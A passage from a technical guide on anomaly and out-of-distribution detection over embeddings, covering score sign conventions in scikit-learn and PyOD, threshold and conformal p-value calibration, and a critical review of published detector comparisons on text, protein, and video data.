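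The Nyström method builds the list from m landmark vectors. Chaudhuri and colleagues use k-means centres as the landmarks. The method computes an input's kernel values with the landmarks, then corrects for the landmarks' similarity to one another. It loses any part of Φ(x) that the landmarks cannot reproduce, so an input far from every landmark maps to nearly zero.

Random features don't depend on the data. Feature j is √(2/m) cos(ωⱼ·x + bⱼ), where ωⱼ is a random Gaussian vector with variance 2γ in each coordinate and bⱼ is a random angle. The error in one kernel value is roughly 1/√m, or 0.03 for 1,000 features. Averaging over the reference set reduces the error only partly, because every vector uses the same features. In the 768-dimensional example with γ = 1/d and ν = 1, the remaining error with 1,000 features has a standard deviation of about 0.01, which is more than the 0.007 by which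 the exact sums for normal inputs vary. Reducing the error to 0.003 takes about 10,000 features, which makes each feature vector longer than the embedding it replaces.

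## Making scores point the same way and setting a threshold

All five detectors can give more anomalous points higher scores, but software often returns scores that run the other way. A one-class SVM's decision function, for example, is lower for more anomalous points.

### What each function returns

Every detector in the Python library PyOD gives larger scores to more anomalous inputs, according to PyOD's *API CheatSheet*. The scikit-learn methods `score_samples` and `decision_function` do the opposite, returning larger values for more normal inputs.

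The wording of scikit-learn's documentation makes a score's direction easy to miss. *IsolationForest* describes the output of both functions as "the anomaly score", and only then adds that lower means more abnormal. *OneClassSVM* describes its decision function as a signed distance, positive for inliers. *EllipticEnvelope*, a class for the Mahalanobis distance, has some functions that return higher values for more abnormal points and others that return lower ones.

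| Function | What it returns by default | To get an anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| `LocalOutlierFactor.score_samples` | −LOF | Negate |
| `LocalOutlierFactor.decision_function` | 1.5 − LOF | Negate |
| `IsolationForest.score_samples` | −s, where s is the original score | Negate |
| `IsolationForest.decision_function` | 0.5 − s | Negate |
| `OneClassSVM.decision_function` | Positive inside the boundary, negative outside | Negate |
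| `EllipticEnvelope.mahalanobis` | Squared distance | Keep |
| `EllipticEnvelope.decision_function` | A constant minus the squared distance | Negate |
| `kneighbors`, for kNN | Plain distances to the neighbours | Keep |
| `decision_function` of any PyOD detector | An anomaly score | Keep |

In scikit-learn, `decision_function` is `score_samples` minus a constant, chosen so that zero is the built-in threshold. The constant doesn't affect the ranking, so both functions give the same AUROC.

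`EllipticEnvelope` is a poor choice for embeddings. It fits the minimum covariance determinant, and its documentation recommends more than d² reference vectors, which is about 590,000 for d = 768. scikit-learn's `LedoitWolf` class also has a `mahalanobis` method and needs far less data.

Papers on OOD detection often report a negative distance as a confidence score, so that a larger score means a more normal input. Sun and colleagues, for example, accept an input when −rₖ(z) is at or above a threshold. Anyone reusing code from such a paper should check whether higher scores mean normal or anomalous.

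### What a wrong sign does

Changing the sign of a score reverses the order of every ID–OOD pair, so an AUROC of 0.92 becomes 0.08.

Reversed labels have the same effect as reversed scores. PyOD labels anomalies 1 and normal inputs 0, while scikit-learn's `predict` returns −1 for anomalies and 1 for normal inputs. AUROC functions usually treat the larger label as the positive class, so with scikit-learn's labels, an anomaly score with a true AUROC of 0.92 would appear to have an AUROC of 0.08.

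Reversing both the sign of the score and the choice of positive class leaves AUROC unchanged, so a paper that scores inputs by negative distance and treats ID as positive will report the same AUROC as one that scores them by distance and treats OOD as positive. Some other measures, such as FPR95, can change. In the earlier example with three ID and two OOD inputs, FPR95 is 1/2 with ID as positive. With OOD as positive, it is 1/3, because a threshold low enough to catch both OOD inputs also flags one of the three ID inputs.

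A common way to get the sign wrong is to negate a score that a wrapper has already negated. Zhao's *Source code for pyod.models.lof* shows that PyOD's LOF class runs scikit-learn's version and negates the result. PyOD does the same for the one-class SVM. Both libraries call the function `decision_function`, so a line such as `scores = -model.decision_function(X)` is correct with scikit-learn but wrong with PyOD, and neither library will raise an error. PyOD also keeps the original scikit-learn model in `detector_`, and scores from that model still need negating.

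Switching libraries can change the detector as well as the sign of its scores. PyOD's one-class SVM defaults to γ = "auto", while scikit-learn's defaults to "scale". The two settings can give very different results on length-normalised embeddings.

### Checking the sign

A short test before any evaluation will catch most of these mistakes without real anomalies:

1. Take a few hundred held-out ID embeddings, prepared exactly as the detector will receive them.
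2. Make a moved copy of each by adding random Gaussian noise to every coordinate, with the same standard deviation as that coordinate has in the reference set.
3. Run both groups through the evaluation code, with the moved copies as the anomalies.

The AUROC should be far above 0.5. A value far below 0.5 means a sign or label is reversed. A value very close to 0.5 suggests another fault, such as a one-class SVM with a kernel so narrow that every new input gets the same score.

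The noise moves each embedding a moderate distance. The average squared length of the step is the sum of the coordinate variances, which is half the average squared distance between two reference vectors. For a one-class SVM with the "scale" setting on standardised embeddings, this lowers a typical kernel value from exp(−2) = 0.135 to exp(−3) = 0.050, which is a clear change but not so large that the score stops responding. A much smaller step could be hard to distinguish from normal variation, and a much larger one would make the test too easy to reveal a badly tuned detector. In hundreds of dimensions, a random step almost never moves an embedding closer to other reference vectors.

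Moving the embeddings directly is a safer way to test the sign than scoring images of random noise or a single colour. Such images look nothing like the normal data, but their embeddings depend on the encoder, and Müller and Hein found that the Mahalanobis distance can score blank images as normal. The test would then fail even though the sign is right.

An AUROC below 0.5 on real OOD data does not prove that the sign is wrong. Graber and colleagues tested Rate-In, a method that measures how stable a network's output is when parts of the network are randomly switched off. Its AUROC was 0.859 on one protein family and 0.337 on another. Reversing the sign would have raised the second AUROC to 0.663 but lowered the first to 0.141.

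If a detector passes the test with moved embeddings and still gets an AUROC below 0.5, it probably does rank those OOD inputs as more normal than the ID ones. Reversing the score's sign would then be tuning the detector on labelled anomalies.

### Putting several detectors on one scale

Even when all the scores point the same way, averaging the raw values makes little sense because their scales differ too much. In the earlier Gaussian example with 5,000 reference vectors, squared Mahalanobis distances average about 908 for new ID inputs, while isolation forest scores with the usual settings always fall between about 0.29 and 0.93. scikit-learn's one-class SVM uses weights that sum to νn instead of 1, so its scores also grow with the size of the reference set.

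A better approach is to convert each score to a percentile, the percentage of held-out ID scores that lie below it. The example compares two inputs, with a standard deviation of 50 for the Mahalanobis scores:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 950 | 900 |
| Isolation forest score | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Average of the raw scores | 475.2 | 450.3 |
| Mahalanobis percentile | 80 | 44 |
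| Isolation forest percentile | 50 | 100 |
| Average percentile | 65 | 72 |

The raw average ranks A higher because the isolation forest's score barely affects that average. Averaging percentiles instead puts B first, since the forest gives B a more anomalous score than any held-out input.

Ranking inputs within a test batch also puts detectors on a common scale, and this is fine for a one-off comparison. In deployment, a percentile against a fixed held-out set is preferable, because an input's rank would depend on the other inputs in its batch.

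Percentiles stop at 100, so every input that scores above the whole held-out set gets the same value, however extreme it is. If the order of the most extreme inputs matters, the user can instead subtract the mean of the held-out scores and divide by their standard deviation. A huge score from one detector can then dominate the average across detectors, which may or may not be desirable.

PyOD's MultiModalOD class, which combines detectors for different kinds of data, standardises scores this way by default. It uses the reference set's own scores, and the Mahalanobis distances among these are too small. In the Gaussian example, an ordinary new input would get a standardised score of about 3.9 instead of 0. This offset does not change the ranking by average score, but the class can also take the maximum, which would then nearly always come from the Mahalanobis distance. The class also gives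 a score of 0 when one kind of data is missing, so an input without that data would look far more normal than one with ordinary data.

PyOD's `predict_proba` function also puts scores on a common scale, from 0 to 1. By default, it maps the lowest reference score to 0 and the highest to 1, which doesn't produce a useful probability. Suppose kNN distances in the reference set run from 2 to 4, apart from one outlier at 20. A new input at distance 4 gets (4 − 2)/(20 − 2) = 0.11, but would get 1 without the outlier.

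Even on a common scale, averaging does not always help. Suppose two detectors have Gaussian scores with independent errors, and one has an AUROC of 0.92. Averaging their standardised scores gives:

| Second detector | AUROC of the average |
|---|---|
| Equally good (0.92) | 0.98 |
| Uninformative (0.50) | 0.84 |
| Equally good but with the wrong sign (0.08) | 0.50 |

The gain in the first row is optimistic, because detectors that share an embedding tend to make the same mistakes. The last row shows that a sign error is harder to notice in an average, because the AUROC is no longer suspiciously far below 0.5 and the result looks as if the embedding contained no useful information. Each detector should therefore pass the sign check on its own before averaging.

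### Setting the threshold from held-out scores

A single detector needs a threshold but no common scale. The software's default thresholds are a poor guide. In scikit-learn, the default is to flag inputs with an LOF above 1.5, a value not tied to any false-alarm rate. PyOD's default is to flag the top 10% of the reference scores, even if the reference set is clean.

Alternatively, the user can choose a false-alarm rate and set the threshold from the held-out ID scores. For a 5% target and 1,000 held-out inputs, the user sorts the scores from lowest to highest, takes the 950th as τ, and flags any input that scores above it. The detector should then mistakenly flag about 5% of new ID inputs.

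The actual rate will differ somewhat from the target, because τ depends on which inputs happened to be in the held-out set. For a target α and m independent held-out inputs, the standard error of the false-alarm rate is about

√(α(1 − α)/m).

With α = 0.05 and m = 1,000, this is about 0.7 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 4% or 6%.

| Held-out inputs | Standard error, 5% target | Standard error, 1% target |
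|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |

The relative error in the estimated rate depends mainly on how many held-out scores lie above the threshold. With 1,000 inputs and a 1% target, about ten do, so the rate is uncertain by about a third of its value. Reducing that uncertainty to a tenth of the rate takes about 100 scores above the threshold, or 10,000 held-out inputs. If many of the inputs are near-copies, such as neighbouring video frames, the error will be larger than these figures suggest.

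Rainey and colleagues set kNN quantile thresholds to flag 1% of normal radar images. On 10,000 new normal images, the thresholds flagged between 1.0% and 1.7%, exceeding the target in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and k. These rates are close enough to the target for many purposes, but the excess is too consistent to be due to chance alone. Part of it is probably because they took the thresholds from distances within the reference set rather than from held-out images.

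### Conformal p-values

A fixed threshold gives only a yes or no. A conformal p-value also shows how unusual an input is compared with the held-out data. For an input z with score s(z) and m held-out ID scores, it is

p(z) = (1 + the number of held-out scores at least as large as s(z)) / (m + 1).

If three of 99 held-out scores are at least as large as the new input's score, p = (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. The user flags the input if p is at or below the target α.

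The formula assumes that the held-out inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. If the new input is ID, its score is then equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, ignoring ties, so the chance that it is among the top 5% is at most 5%. This bound holds for any distribution and any detector, even one that is useless at finding anomalies.

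The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself, so p is never zero. With m = 99, the smallest possible value is 1/100 = 0.01, however extreme the input. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 held-out inputs. With 1,000 held-out inputs and a 5% target, the rule uses the 951st score as the threshold instead of the 950th, so the correction matters mainly for small held-out sets.

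Exchangeability fails if the cameras have changed since the held-out data was collected, or if the held-out data comes from patients in one hospital and the new inputs come from another. It also fails if the user uses reference-set scores instead of held-out ones.

The guarantee is also an average over all possible held-out sets. With sets of 1,000, the actual rate varies from set to set by about 0.7 percentage points around a 5% target. A p-value of 0.01 means that at most 1% of normal inputs would get a p-value this low, not that the input has a 1% chance of being normal.

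Graber and colleagues suggest ranking each new score from a generative-model detector among the scores of held-out ID calibration data, then translating the percentile into a low, medium or high risk. A risk level is probably easier for most users to interpret than a raw distance.

### Thresholds tuned on labelled anomalies

Graber and colleagues used one-class fitting for their five classical detectors but tuned the thresholds on OOD examples. For each protein family they treated as OOD, they set aside some labelled ID and OOD examples and picked the threshold with the highest F1. Users can't choose a threshold this way unless they know in advance what the anomalies will be.

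Tuning the threshold for F1 also leaves the false-alarm rate uncontrolled. Across the seven families, the tuned thresholds flagged between 7% and 44% of normal inputs. A threshold set only from held-out ID scores would have been the same for every family.

A weak detector can have a fairly high F1 when half the test inputs are OOD. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. On one family of heat-shock proteins, the best of the five detectors had an AUROC of 0.659 but an F1 of 0.753, and it flagged 44% of the normal inputs. Graber and colleagues make a similar point and treat AUROC as their main measure.

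### When anomalies are rare

Precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD, depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are. If π is their share of all inputs,

precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

Recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches, and specificity is the share of ID inputs that it accepts. On HIV proteases, the best detector in Graber and colleagues' study had a recall of 0.837 and a specificity of 0.895. For 10,000 inputs, the same detector and threshold would give:

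| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,185 | 525 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 837 | 945 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 84 | 1,040 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,049 | 0.008 |

Nearly nine in ten alarms were real in the balanced test, but fewer than one in ten are real when 1% of inputs are OOD. The AUROC is 0.922 in every row because it does not depend on how common OOD inputs are.

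If 1% of inputs are anomalies, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10.5% to about 0.85%, with recall unchanged, for half the alarms to be real. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss more anomalies. How many more it would miss depends on the highest ID scores, and AUROC gives little information about those.

When anomalies are this rare, the most practical way to set a threshold is often by the number of alarms people can check. A team that receives 10,000 inputs a day and can review 50 needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. A threshold set for that rate on 1,000 held-out inputs would depend on the five highest scores, so the actual number of false alarms could easily be 30 or 70 a day.

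## What measured comparisons found

Most published comparisons of these detectors report AUROC, which measures how well each detector ranks inputs, regardless of the threshold. The largest comparisons use text.

### Clean text embeddings

In the August 2026 version of Text-ADBench, Xiao and Fan built 12 detection tasks from eight text collections. They computed 33 embeddings for each task, with encoders ranging from GloVe, an early set of word vectors, to large language models and three OpenAI encoders. On every embedding they ran kNN with k = 3, LOF with k = 30, isolation forest, and a one-class SVM with an RBF kernel. They did not test the Mahalanobis distance.

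The dataset sizes imply that the detectors were fitted only on normal data. In the DBpedia tasks, for example, the normal data is one class of 45,000 encyclopaedia entries. The reference set has 20,000 entries and the test set has about 25,000 normal entries plus the anomalies, so the reference set and the normal test entries together account for the whole class.

Xiao and Fan also trained three kinds of neural network on the embeddings. An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild normal embeddings and scores an input by its reconstruction error. Deep SVDD learns a mapping that packs normal data into a small sphere, and DPAD learns a low-dimensional space in which it applies kNN.

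| Detector | Mean over all embeddings | Same, each collection counted once | Best embedding for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 0.783 | 0.710 | 0.882 |
| kNN | 0.777 | 0.713 | 0.907 |
| One-class SVM | 0.747 | 0.685 | 0.897 |
| Isolation forest | 0.680 | 0.628 | 0.805 |
| Autoencoder | 0.789 | 0.725 | 0.895 |
| DPAD | 0.751 | 0.701 | 0.873 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.701 | 0.652 | 0.850 |

Whether LOF or kNN ranks higher depends on how the tasks are averaged. LOF leads by half a percentage point in the plain mean over all 12 tasks, but five of those tasks come from DBpedia, and LOF beat kNN on all five. If DBpedia is counted as one task, kNN is slightly ahead. Both gaps are too small to guide a choice.

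With the best embedding for each task, kNN ranks first among the classical detectors and LOF drops to third. Choosing that embedding requires labelled anomalies, and taking the best of 33 results favours detectors whose results vary a lot. The one-class SVM gained 15 percentage points from this selection, while LOF gained 10.

Much of the one-class SVM's gain came from the Enron task, where emails from two busy accounts are normal and emails from accounts with only one message are anomalies. The one-class SVM scored above 0.97 on seven of the nine Mistral embeddings but at most 0.834 with any other encoder. If 0.834 had been its best Enron result, its average in the last column would have been 0.883, level with LOF. The cause is unclear, but it probably has to do with the kernel and its width, because kernel density estimation also reached 0.98 or more on several of the same embeddings.

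The isolation forest had the lowest mean of the four classical detectors on all 12 tasks, although it was only 0.3 points behind LOF on Reuters news.

The neural networks had no clear advantage overall. The autoencoder's mean was 0.6 points above LOF's, and kNN beat the autoencoder when each detector used its best embedding. But on Enron, the autoencoder averaged 0.875 and DPAD 0.868, well above LOF's 0.813.

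DPAD's overall mean may also understate how well it works. It scored exactly 0.500 with all three OpenAI encoders on Enron, Reuters and a collection of newsgroup posts, which looks more like failed training than weak detection. Without those encoders, its mean on Reuters rises from 0.830 to 0.862.

An earlier benchmark, NLP-ADBench, also assumed clean reference sets. It covered eight text datasets with embeddings from BERT and one OpenAI encoder. According to Cao and colleagues, its main finding was that no single model did best on every dataset, which agrees with Text-ADBench.

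### How much the ranking depends on the embedding

Someone with one encoder needs to know how the detectors compare on that encoder's embeddings. These are the Text-ADBench results for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large on five tasks:

| Task | kNN | LOF | One-class SVM | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 0.625 | 0.568 | 0.530 | 0.496 |
| Enron emails | 0.888 | 0.909 | 0.790 | 0.754 |
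| IMDB film reviews | 0.734 | 0.647 | 0.560 | 0.519 |
| Reuters news | 0.966 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.915 |
| Text-message spam | 0.780 | 0.863 | 0.738 | 0.581 |

Three different detectors come first on at least one task, and the isolation forest comes last on all five.

The IMDB row also helps answer the earlier question of whether these embeddings contain the reviewer's opinion. This embedding averaged only 0.548 across ten detectors, but kNN reached 0.734. The embedding therefore contains information that separates positive reviews from negative ones, but most of the detectors failed to use it.

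Xiao and Fan also asked two small language models, Mistral 7B and LLaMA-3 8B, to score texts directly, with 100 normal texts and ten to score in each prompt. On single sentences from film reviews, the prompted models reached 0.821 and 0.809, while kNN on embeddings from the same model families reached 0.537 and 0.485. Language models easily recognise the difference between praise and criticism, but that difference has little effect on distances between embeddings.

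Over all 12 tasks, prompting did much worse than kNN, averaging 0.559 and 0.546 against 0.792 and 0.768. LLaMA-3 scored exactly 0.500 on three tasks, as if it had given every text the same score. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, so these averages are probably a poor guide to how well prompting a current model would work.

Even two versions of the same encoder can reverse the ranking. Xiao and Fan used LLaMA-2 after training it to predict masked tokens, and again after further contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of related texts together. The results for text-message spam were:

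| LLaMA-2 version and pooling | kNN | LOF | One-class SVM | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-token training, mean | 0.240 | 0.575 | 0.833 | 0.788 |
| Added contrastive training, end-of-sequence | 0.946 | 0.793 | 0.947 | 0.928 |

kNN went from far below chance to almost level with the best detector. In the first row, spam probably lies away from the centre of the normal messages but close to a few of them, which would explain why kNN ranks it as normal while the one-class SVM does not. The reference set was clean, so contamination cannot explain kNN's failure there.

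Xiao and Fan propose a shortcut for choosing a detector, but cases like this limit its usefulness. They hid half of the AUROCs for each task and predicted each one by multiplying a number assigned to the embedding by a number assigned to the detector. The predictions were off by 2.5% to 7.0% on average, depending on the task. At an AUROC of 0.80, that is an error of 2 to 6 percentage points, far more than the average gap between kNN and LOF. Because the assigned numbers are positive, the method also ranks the detectors in the same order for every embedding, which the LLaMA-2 results contradict. It could help rule out a very poor combination of embedding and detector but can't choose between two good ones.

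### Text embeddings with anomalies in the reference set

Cao and colleagues found a different order in TAD-Bench. They fitted PyOD's detectors to six datasets in which 2.9% to 4.5% of the texts were anomalies, and left those anomalies in the fitting data. The table shows the results with default settings, averaged over three OpenAI encoders:

| Dataset | Anomalies | kNN | LOF | One-class SVM | Isolation forest |
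|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 146 spam | 0.869 | 0.391 | 0.940 | 0.898 |
| Text messages | 144 spam | 0.240 | 0.500 | 0.654 | 0.628 |
| COVID-19 news | 53 fake | 0.934 | 0.779 | 0.867 | 0.785 |
| Political statements | 62 false | 0.779 | 0.746 | 0.694 | 0.603 |
| Tweets (Hate-Speech) | 124 hateful | 0.635 | 0.410 | 0.455 | 0.472 |
| Tweets (OLID) | 21 offensive | 0.544 | 0.537 | 0.519 | 0.518 |
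| Mean | | 0.667 | 0.561 | 0.688 | 0.651 |

Cao and colleagues call kNN one of the most robust detectors because it had one of the best average ranks. Among these four detectors, it came first on four of the six datasets. But its AUROC on the text-message dataset was so far below chance that the one-class SVM has the higher mean across all six. Without that dataset, the mean is 0.752 for kNN and 0.695 for the one-class SVM.

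LOF did worst overall, in large part because of the spam emails. Its mean on the four datasets without spam is 0.618, between the one-class SVM's 0.634 and the isolation forest's 0.595. LOF probably did poorly on spam because the spam forms compact clusters, which LOF tends to miss when they are in the fitted data. The hateful and offensive tweets were instead scattered among normal ones.

That explanation is plausible, but Cao and colleagues did not test it directly. They tried values of k up to 40, and using the best one for each encoder raised LOF's mean on emails only from 0.391 to 0.462. The data contained 146 spam emails, so k would probably have to exceed 145 before LOF had to compare spam with normal emails. Clustering also does not explain why LOF was 22 points behind kNN on hateful tweets, because those were scattered.

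Their search over settings changed the ranking too. These are the means over the same six datasets and three encoders:

| Detector | Default settings | Best setting in the search |
|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.667 | 0.682 |
| Isolation forest | 0.651 | 0.659 |
| LOF | 0.561 | 0.594 |
| One-class SVM | 0.688 | 0.560 |

The one-class SVM went from first to last because the search did not include its default setting. PyOD's default γ is about 0.00065 for two of these encoders, and the smallest value in the search was 0.05. On standardised embeddings from those two encoders, γ = 0.05 would make a typical kernel value about exp(−154), and the detector would barely function. On length-normalised embeddings, the same γ would give a wide kernel and should do little harm. The drop therefore suggests that the embeddings were standardised or had large values for some other reason. The result reflects a poor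 range of settings more than a weakness of the detector.

### What contamination does to the ranking

The text-message dataset offers a closer look at contamination, because both benchmarks took it from the same collection of 5,574 messages and used the same three OpenAI encoders. The AUROCs below are averages over those encoders:

| Detector | Text-ADBench, clean | TAD-Bench, 2.9% spam | Change |
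|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.777 | 0.240 | −0.537 |
| LOF | 0.864 | 0.500 | −0.364 |
| One-class SVM | 0.744 | 0.654 | −0.090 |
| Isolation forest | 0.610 | 0.628 | +0.018 |

The two detectors that rely on a few neighbours, k-nearest neighbours and LOF, lost the most, as expected if the messages used for fitting include near-copies of the spam. Small subsamples protect the isolation forest from these copies, and a one-class SVM with a wide kernel averages over many messages, so a few copies affect it less.

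This is still not a controlled experiment. The clean reference set had 3,000 messages, while TAD-Bench fitted the detectors to 4,969. The values of k differed, the test sets contained different amounts of spam, and the embeddings may have been prepared differently. Isolating the effect would require fitting each detector twice on the same embeddings with the same settings, once with the spam and once without it, and scoring the same new messages both times.

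Bershtman and Cohen's results on the original features of 47 tabular datasets are closer to such a test. Contamination again hurt the neighbour-based detectors most, but here LOF lost more than kNN.

Pasarkar and Dieng's results on contaminated image data only partly fit this pattern. The isolation forest narrowly beat kNN on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, but kNN had the higher mean across five collections with both encoders. Contamination seems to narrow kNN's lead over the isolation forest, and whether it reverses the order may depend on how tightly the anomalies cluster.

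### Protein–molecule pairs

Unusually, Graber and colleagues tested all five detectors on the same set of embeddings. For each protein–molecule pair, they averaged the GEMS encoder's output over several randomised passes, then standardised the average.

Seven of the eight test sets are protein families missing from the training data. The eighth, CASF2016, is a standard benchmark for predicting binding strength. The training data excludes its closest matches but not whole families, so CASF2016 represents a milder shift.

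They compared the classical detectors with a new one based on a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noise into realistic examples. The diffusion detector follows each input as the model gradually transforms it into noise, and records 19 statistics, including the likelihood and how winding the path is. These are the AUROCs:

| Test set | Best of the five classical detectors | Diffusion detector |
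|---|---|---|
| CASF2016 | 0.554 | 0.708 |
| Heat-shock proteins | 0.659 | 0.939 |
| Oestrogen receptors | 0.721 | 0.754 |
| Carbonic anhydrases | 0.728 | 0.951 |
| Protein kinases | 0.804 | 0.842 |
| Transporter proteins | 0.919 | 0.639 |
| HIV proteases | 0.922 | 0.963 |
| Urokinase-type proteins | 0.928 | 0.888 |

The diffusion detector performed best on six of the eight sets, but it had the advantage of fitting one density to ID examples and another to OOD examples of the shift under test. It was therefore not a one-class detector in the sense used here. The classical detectors were fitted only to ID data, yet they performed clearly better on transporter proteins and four points better on urokinase-type proteins.

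The classical column has its own advantage, because Graber and colleagues used the OOD labels to pick the best of the five detectors for each set. It shows how well these embeddings can work with the right detector, but it doesn't rank the five overall.

The low result on CASF2016 is not necessarily a fault. The set originally came from the same source as the training data, and the diffusion detector also did worse on it than on most of the other sets.

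Different kinds of score can fail on different inputs. The diffusion model assigned higher likelihoods to the carbonic anhydrase pairs than to its own training data, probably because the molecules are small and simple. Combining the likelihood with the other 18 statistics corrected this and gave the AUROC of 0.951. The best classical detector on the GEMS embeddings reached 0.728 without a similar correction.

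### Surveillance video from a new scene

A change in the normal data can matter far more than the choice between two detectors. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) tested this with surveillance video. The reference sets contained only normal frames, such as those of people walking along a path, and the anomalies included bicycles, carts and people running. Rashidi embedded each frame with four frozen image encoders and normalised the embeddings to unit length.

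The kNN score was one minus the mean cosine similarity to the five nearest reference frames. The Mahalanobis distance used a single Gaussian with a shrunken covariance. Rashidi fitted both to one dataset at a time and tested them on that dataset and on the others. The averages over three datasets and four encoders were:

| Detector | Same dataset | Different dataset | Worst result on a different dataset |
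|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.707 | 0.505 | 0.374 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.704 | 0.497 | 0.354 |

Changing the scene lowered performance by about 20 percentage points, while changing the detector altered it by less than one. The choice of encoder also mattered little on average. With a fourth dataset added, kNN's mean score ranged from 0.686 (ResNet-50) to 0.725 (DINOv2) on the same dataset, and from 0.490 to 0.511 on different datasets.

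The experiment doesn't support Rashidi's conclusion that the detectors cannot reliably flag even a change in the data once the background changes. In the tests on a different dataset, both the normal and the anomalous frames came from a scene absent from the reference set, so both were out-of-distribution. A detector could give all of them high scores and still have an AUROC of 0.5, because AUROC here measures only whether the anomalous frames (bicycles) score higher than the normal ones (pedestrians). Testing for a change of scene would require comparing new frames from the old camera with frames from the new one, and these detectors might separate those very well.

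To find unusual events, each new camera needs its own normal data, because a reference set from one camera gives no useful ranking of events on another. More varied reference data may help in some cases. With DINOv2, a reference set from ShanghaiTech, which covers many scenes, gave 0.714 on UCSD Ped2, the best result for any pair of different datasets. But the same reference set gave only 0.486 on Avenue, another campus scene.

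Even with the right camera, an AUROC near 0.70 was far from useful. At a threshold that caught 90% of the anomalous frames, kNN would raise about 26,000 false alarms an hour on a camera that records 36,000 frames an hour (ten a second).

### Which rankings recur

The comparisons differ too much for a single overall ranking, but some orders appear more than once:

| Study | Data | Reference set | Order by mean AUROC | Main caveat |
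|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Fan | Text, 33 embeddings | Clean | LOF and kNN about equal, one-class SVM, isolation forest | The order changes with the embedding |
| Cao and colleagues | Text, three OpenAI encoders | 2.9–4.5% anomalies | One-class SVM, kNN, isolation forest, LOF | One dataset keeps kNN from first place |
| Pasarkar and Dieng | Images, two encoders | Contaminated | kNN, isolation forest | Different preparation for each detector |
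| Bershtman and Cohen | 47 tables | Clean | kNN, LOF, isolation forest | Original features, not embeddings |
| Bershtman and Cohen | 47 tables | Contaminated | Isolation forest, kNN, LOF | Original features, not embeddings |
| Graber and colleagues | Protein–molecule pairs | Clean | No overall order | Only the best of five for each test set |
| Rashidi | Video, four encoders | Clean | kNN and Mahalanobis about equal | Only two detectors |

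In both the text and tabular comparisons, the isolation forest performed worse than kNN and LOF on clean data, while LOF performed worse than kNN and the isolation forest on contaminated data. These two patterns are the best supported, partly because the way the detectors work gives reason to expect them.

It is unclear whether kNN or LOF performs better on clean embeddings. LOF did better on eight of the 12 Text-ADBench tasks, but five of those came from DBpedia. The one-class SVM's rank is even less certain, since it came first or last in TAD-Bench depending on γ.

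The evidence is most limited for the Mahalanobis distance, because neither text benchmark included it. Rashidi found that it performed as well as kNN on video frames, and the ImageNet comparisons that used class labels gave conflicting results about which of the two is better.

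## Judging a comparison and choosing a detector without anomalies

### Picking the winner on the test set

A comparison can accurately report an AUROC that no user would have got. For example, Graber and colleagues reported the best AUROC from five detectors on each of their eight test sets. They don't name the winning detectors, so nobody can copy their choices. They call the figure a "generous reference", which is fair because it overstates what a user would get by picking one of the five in advance.

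Part of the overstatement is luck. Suppose all five detectors have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measured value has a random error with standard error σ. The highest of five independent Gaussian errors averages 1.16σ. A standard formula for σ then gives:

| Test inputs (ID + OOD) | σ | Expected best of five, independent errors | Expected best of five, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
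| 50 + 50 | 0.045 | 0.852 | 0.837 |
| 200 + 200 | 0.022 | 0.826 | 0.818 |
| 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.812 | 0.808 |

The last column is more realistic, because all five detectors score the same test inputs and so share some of their errors.

The rest of the overstatement comes from real differences between detectors that a user can't foresee. On the five Text-ADBench tasks compared earlier, using embeddings from OpenAI's largest encoder, kNN has the highest mean AUROC of the four detectors, 0.799. Choosing the best detector for each task raises the mean to 0.825. Each test set has more than 2,500 texts, so luck explains little of that gap. To get 0.825, a user would have to know beforehand that the one-class SVM works best on Reuters news and LOF works best on spam.

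Graber and colleagues' error ranges don't cover this problem. They redrew the ID test examples many times but kept the OOD examples fixed, so the ranges also leave out the uncertainty from having a small OOD set, which is only 204 pairs for the smallest protein family.

A fairer test would choose the detector with the best mean on seven sets, record its AUROC on the eighth, and repeat this with each set held out in turn. A comparison can also report results under several selection rules. *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?* (2018) ranked detectors under three rules. One chose settings by test AUROC, and another used labelled anomalies added to the training data.

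### When the "anomalous" class is not unusual

The choice of anomalies can also undermine a comparison. Researchers often take a labelled dataset, hold out one class as the anomaly, fit the detector on the other classes without labels, and repeat this for every class. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, argue that this test can fail when the held-out class overlaps the others in the representation. Many held-out examples then lie in dense normal regions and some normal examples lie in sparse ones, so the AUROC can fall to 0.5 or well below.

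Their diagnostic, neighbourhood class leakage, requires class labels but no training. For each example i, it measures how many of the k nearest neighbours belong to another class:

ℓₖ(i) = (number of neighbours with a different label)/k.

If 7 of an image's 10 nearest neighbours come from other classes, its leakage is 0.7. The dataset's leakage is the average over all examples. With ten equally large classes, a representation that ignored class would have a leakage of about 0.9.

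They tested kNN, LOF and the isolation forest on three ten-class datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a subset of ImageNet). The detectors received either raw pixels or the compressed codes of a variational autoencoder. The results are averages over the three detectors:

| Dataset | Representation | Leakage | AUROCs below 0.5 | AUROCs close to 0.5 | Direction instability |
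|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 7% | 0.10 |
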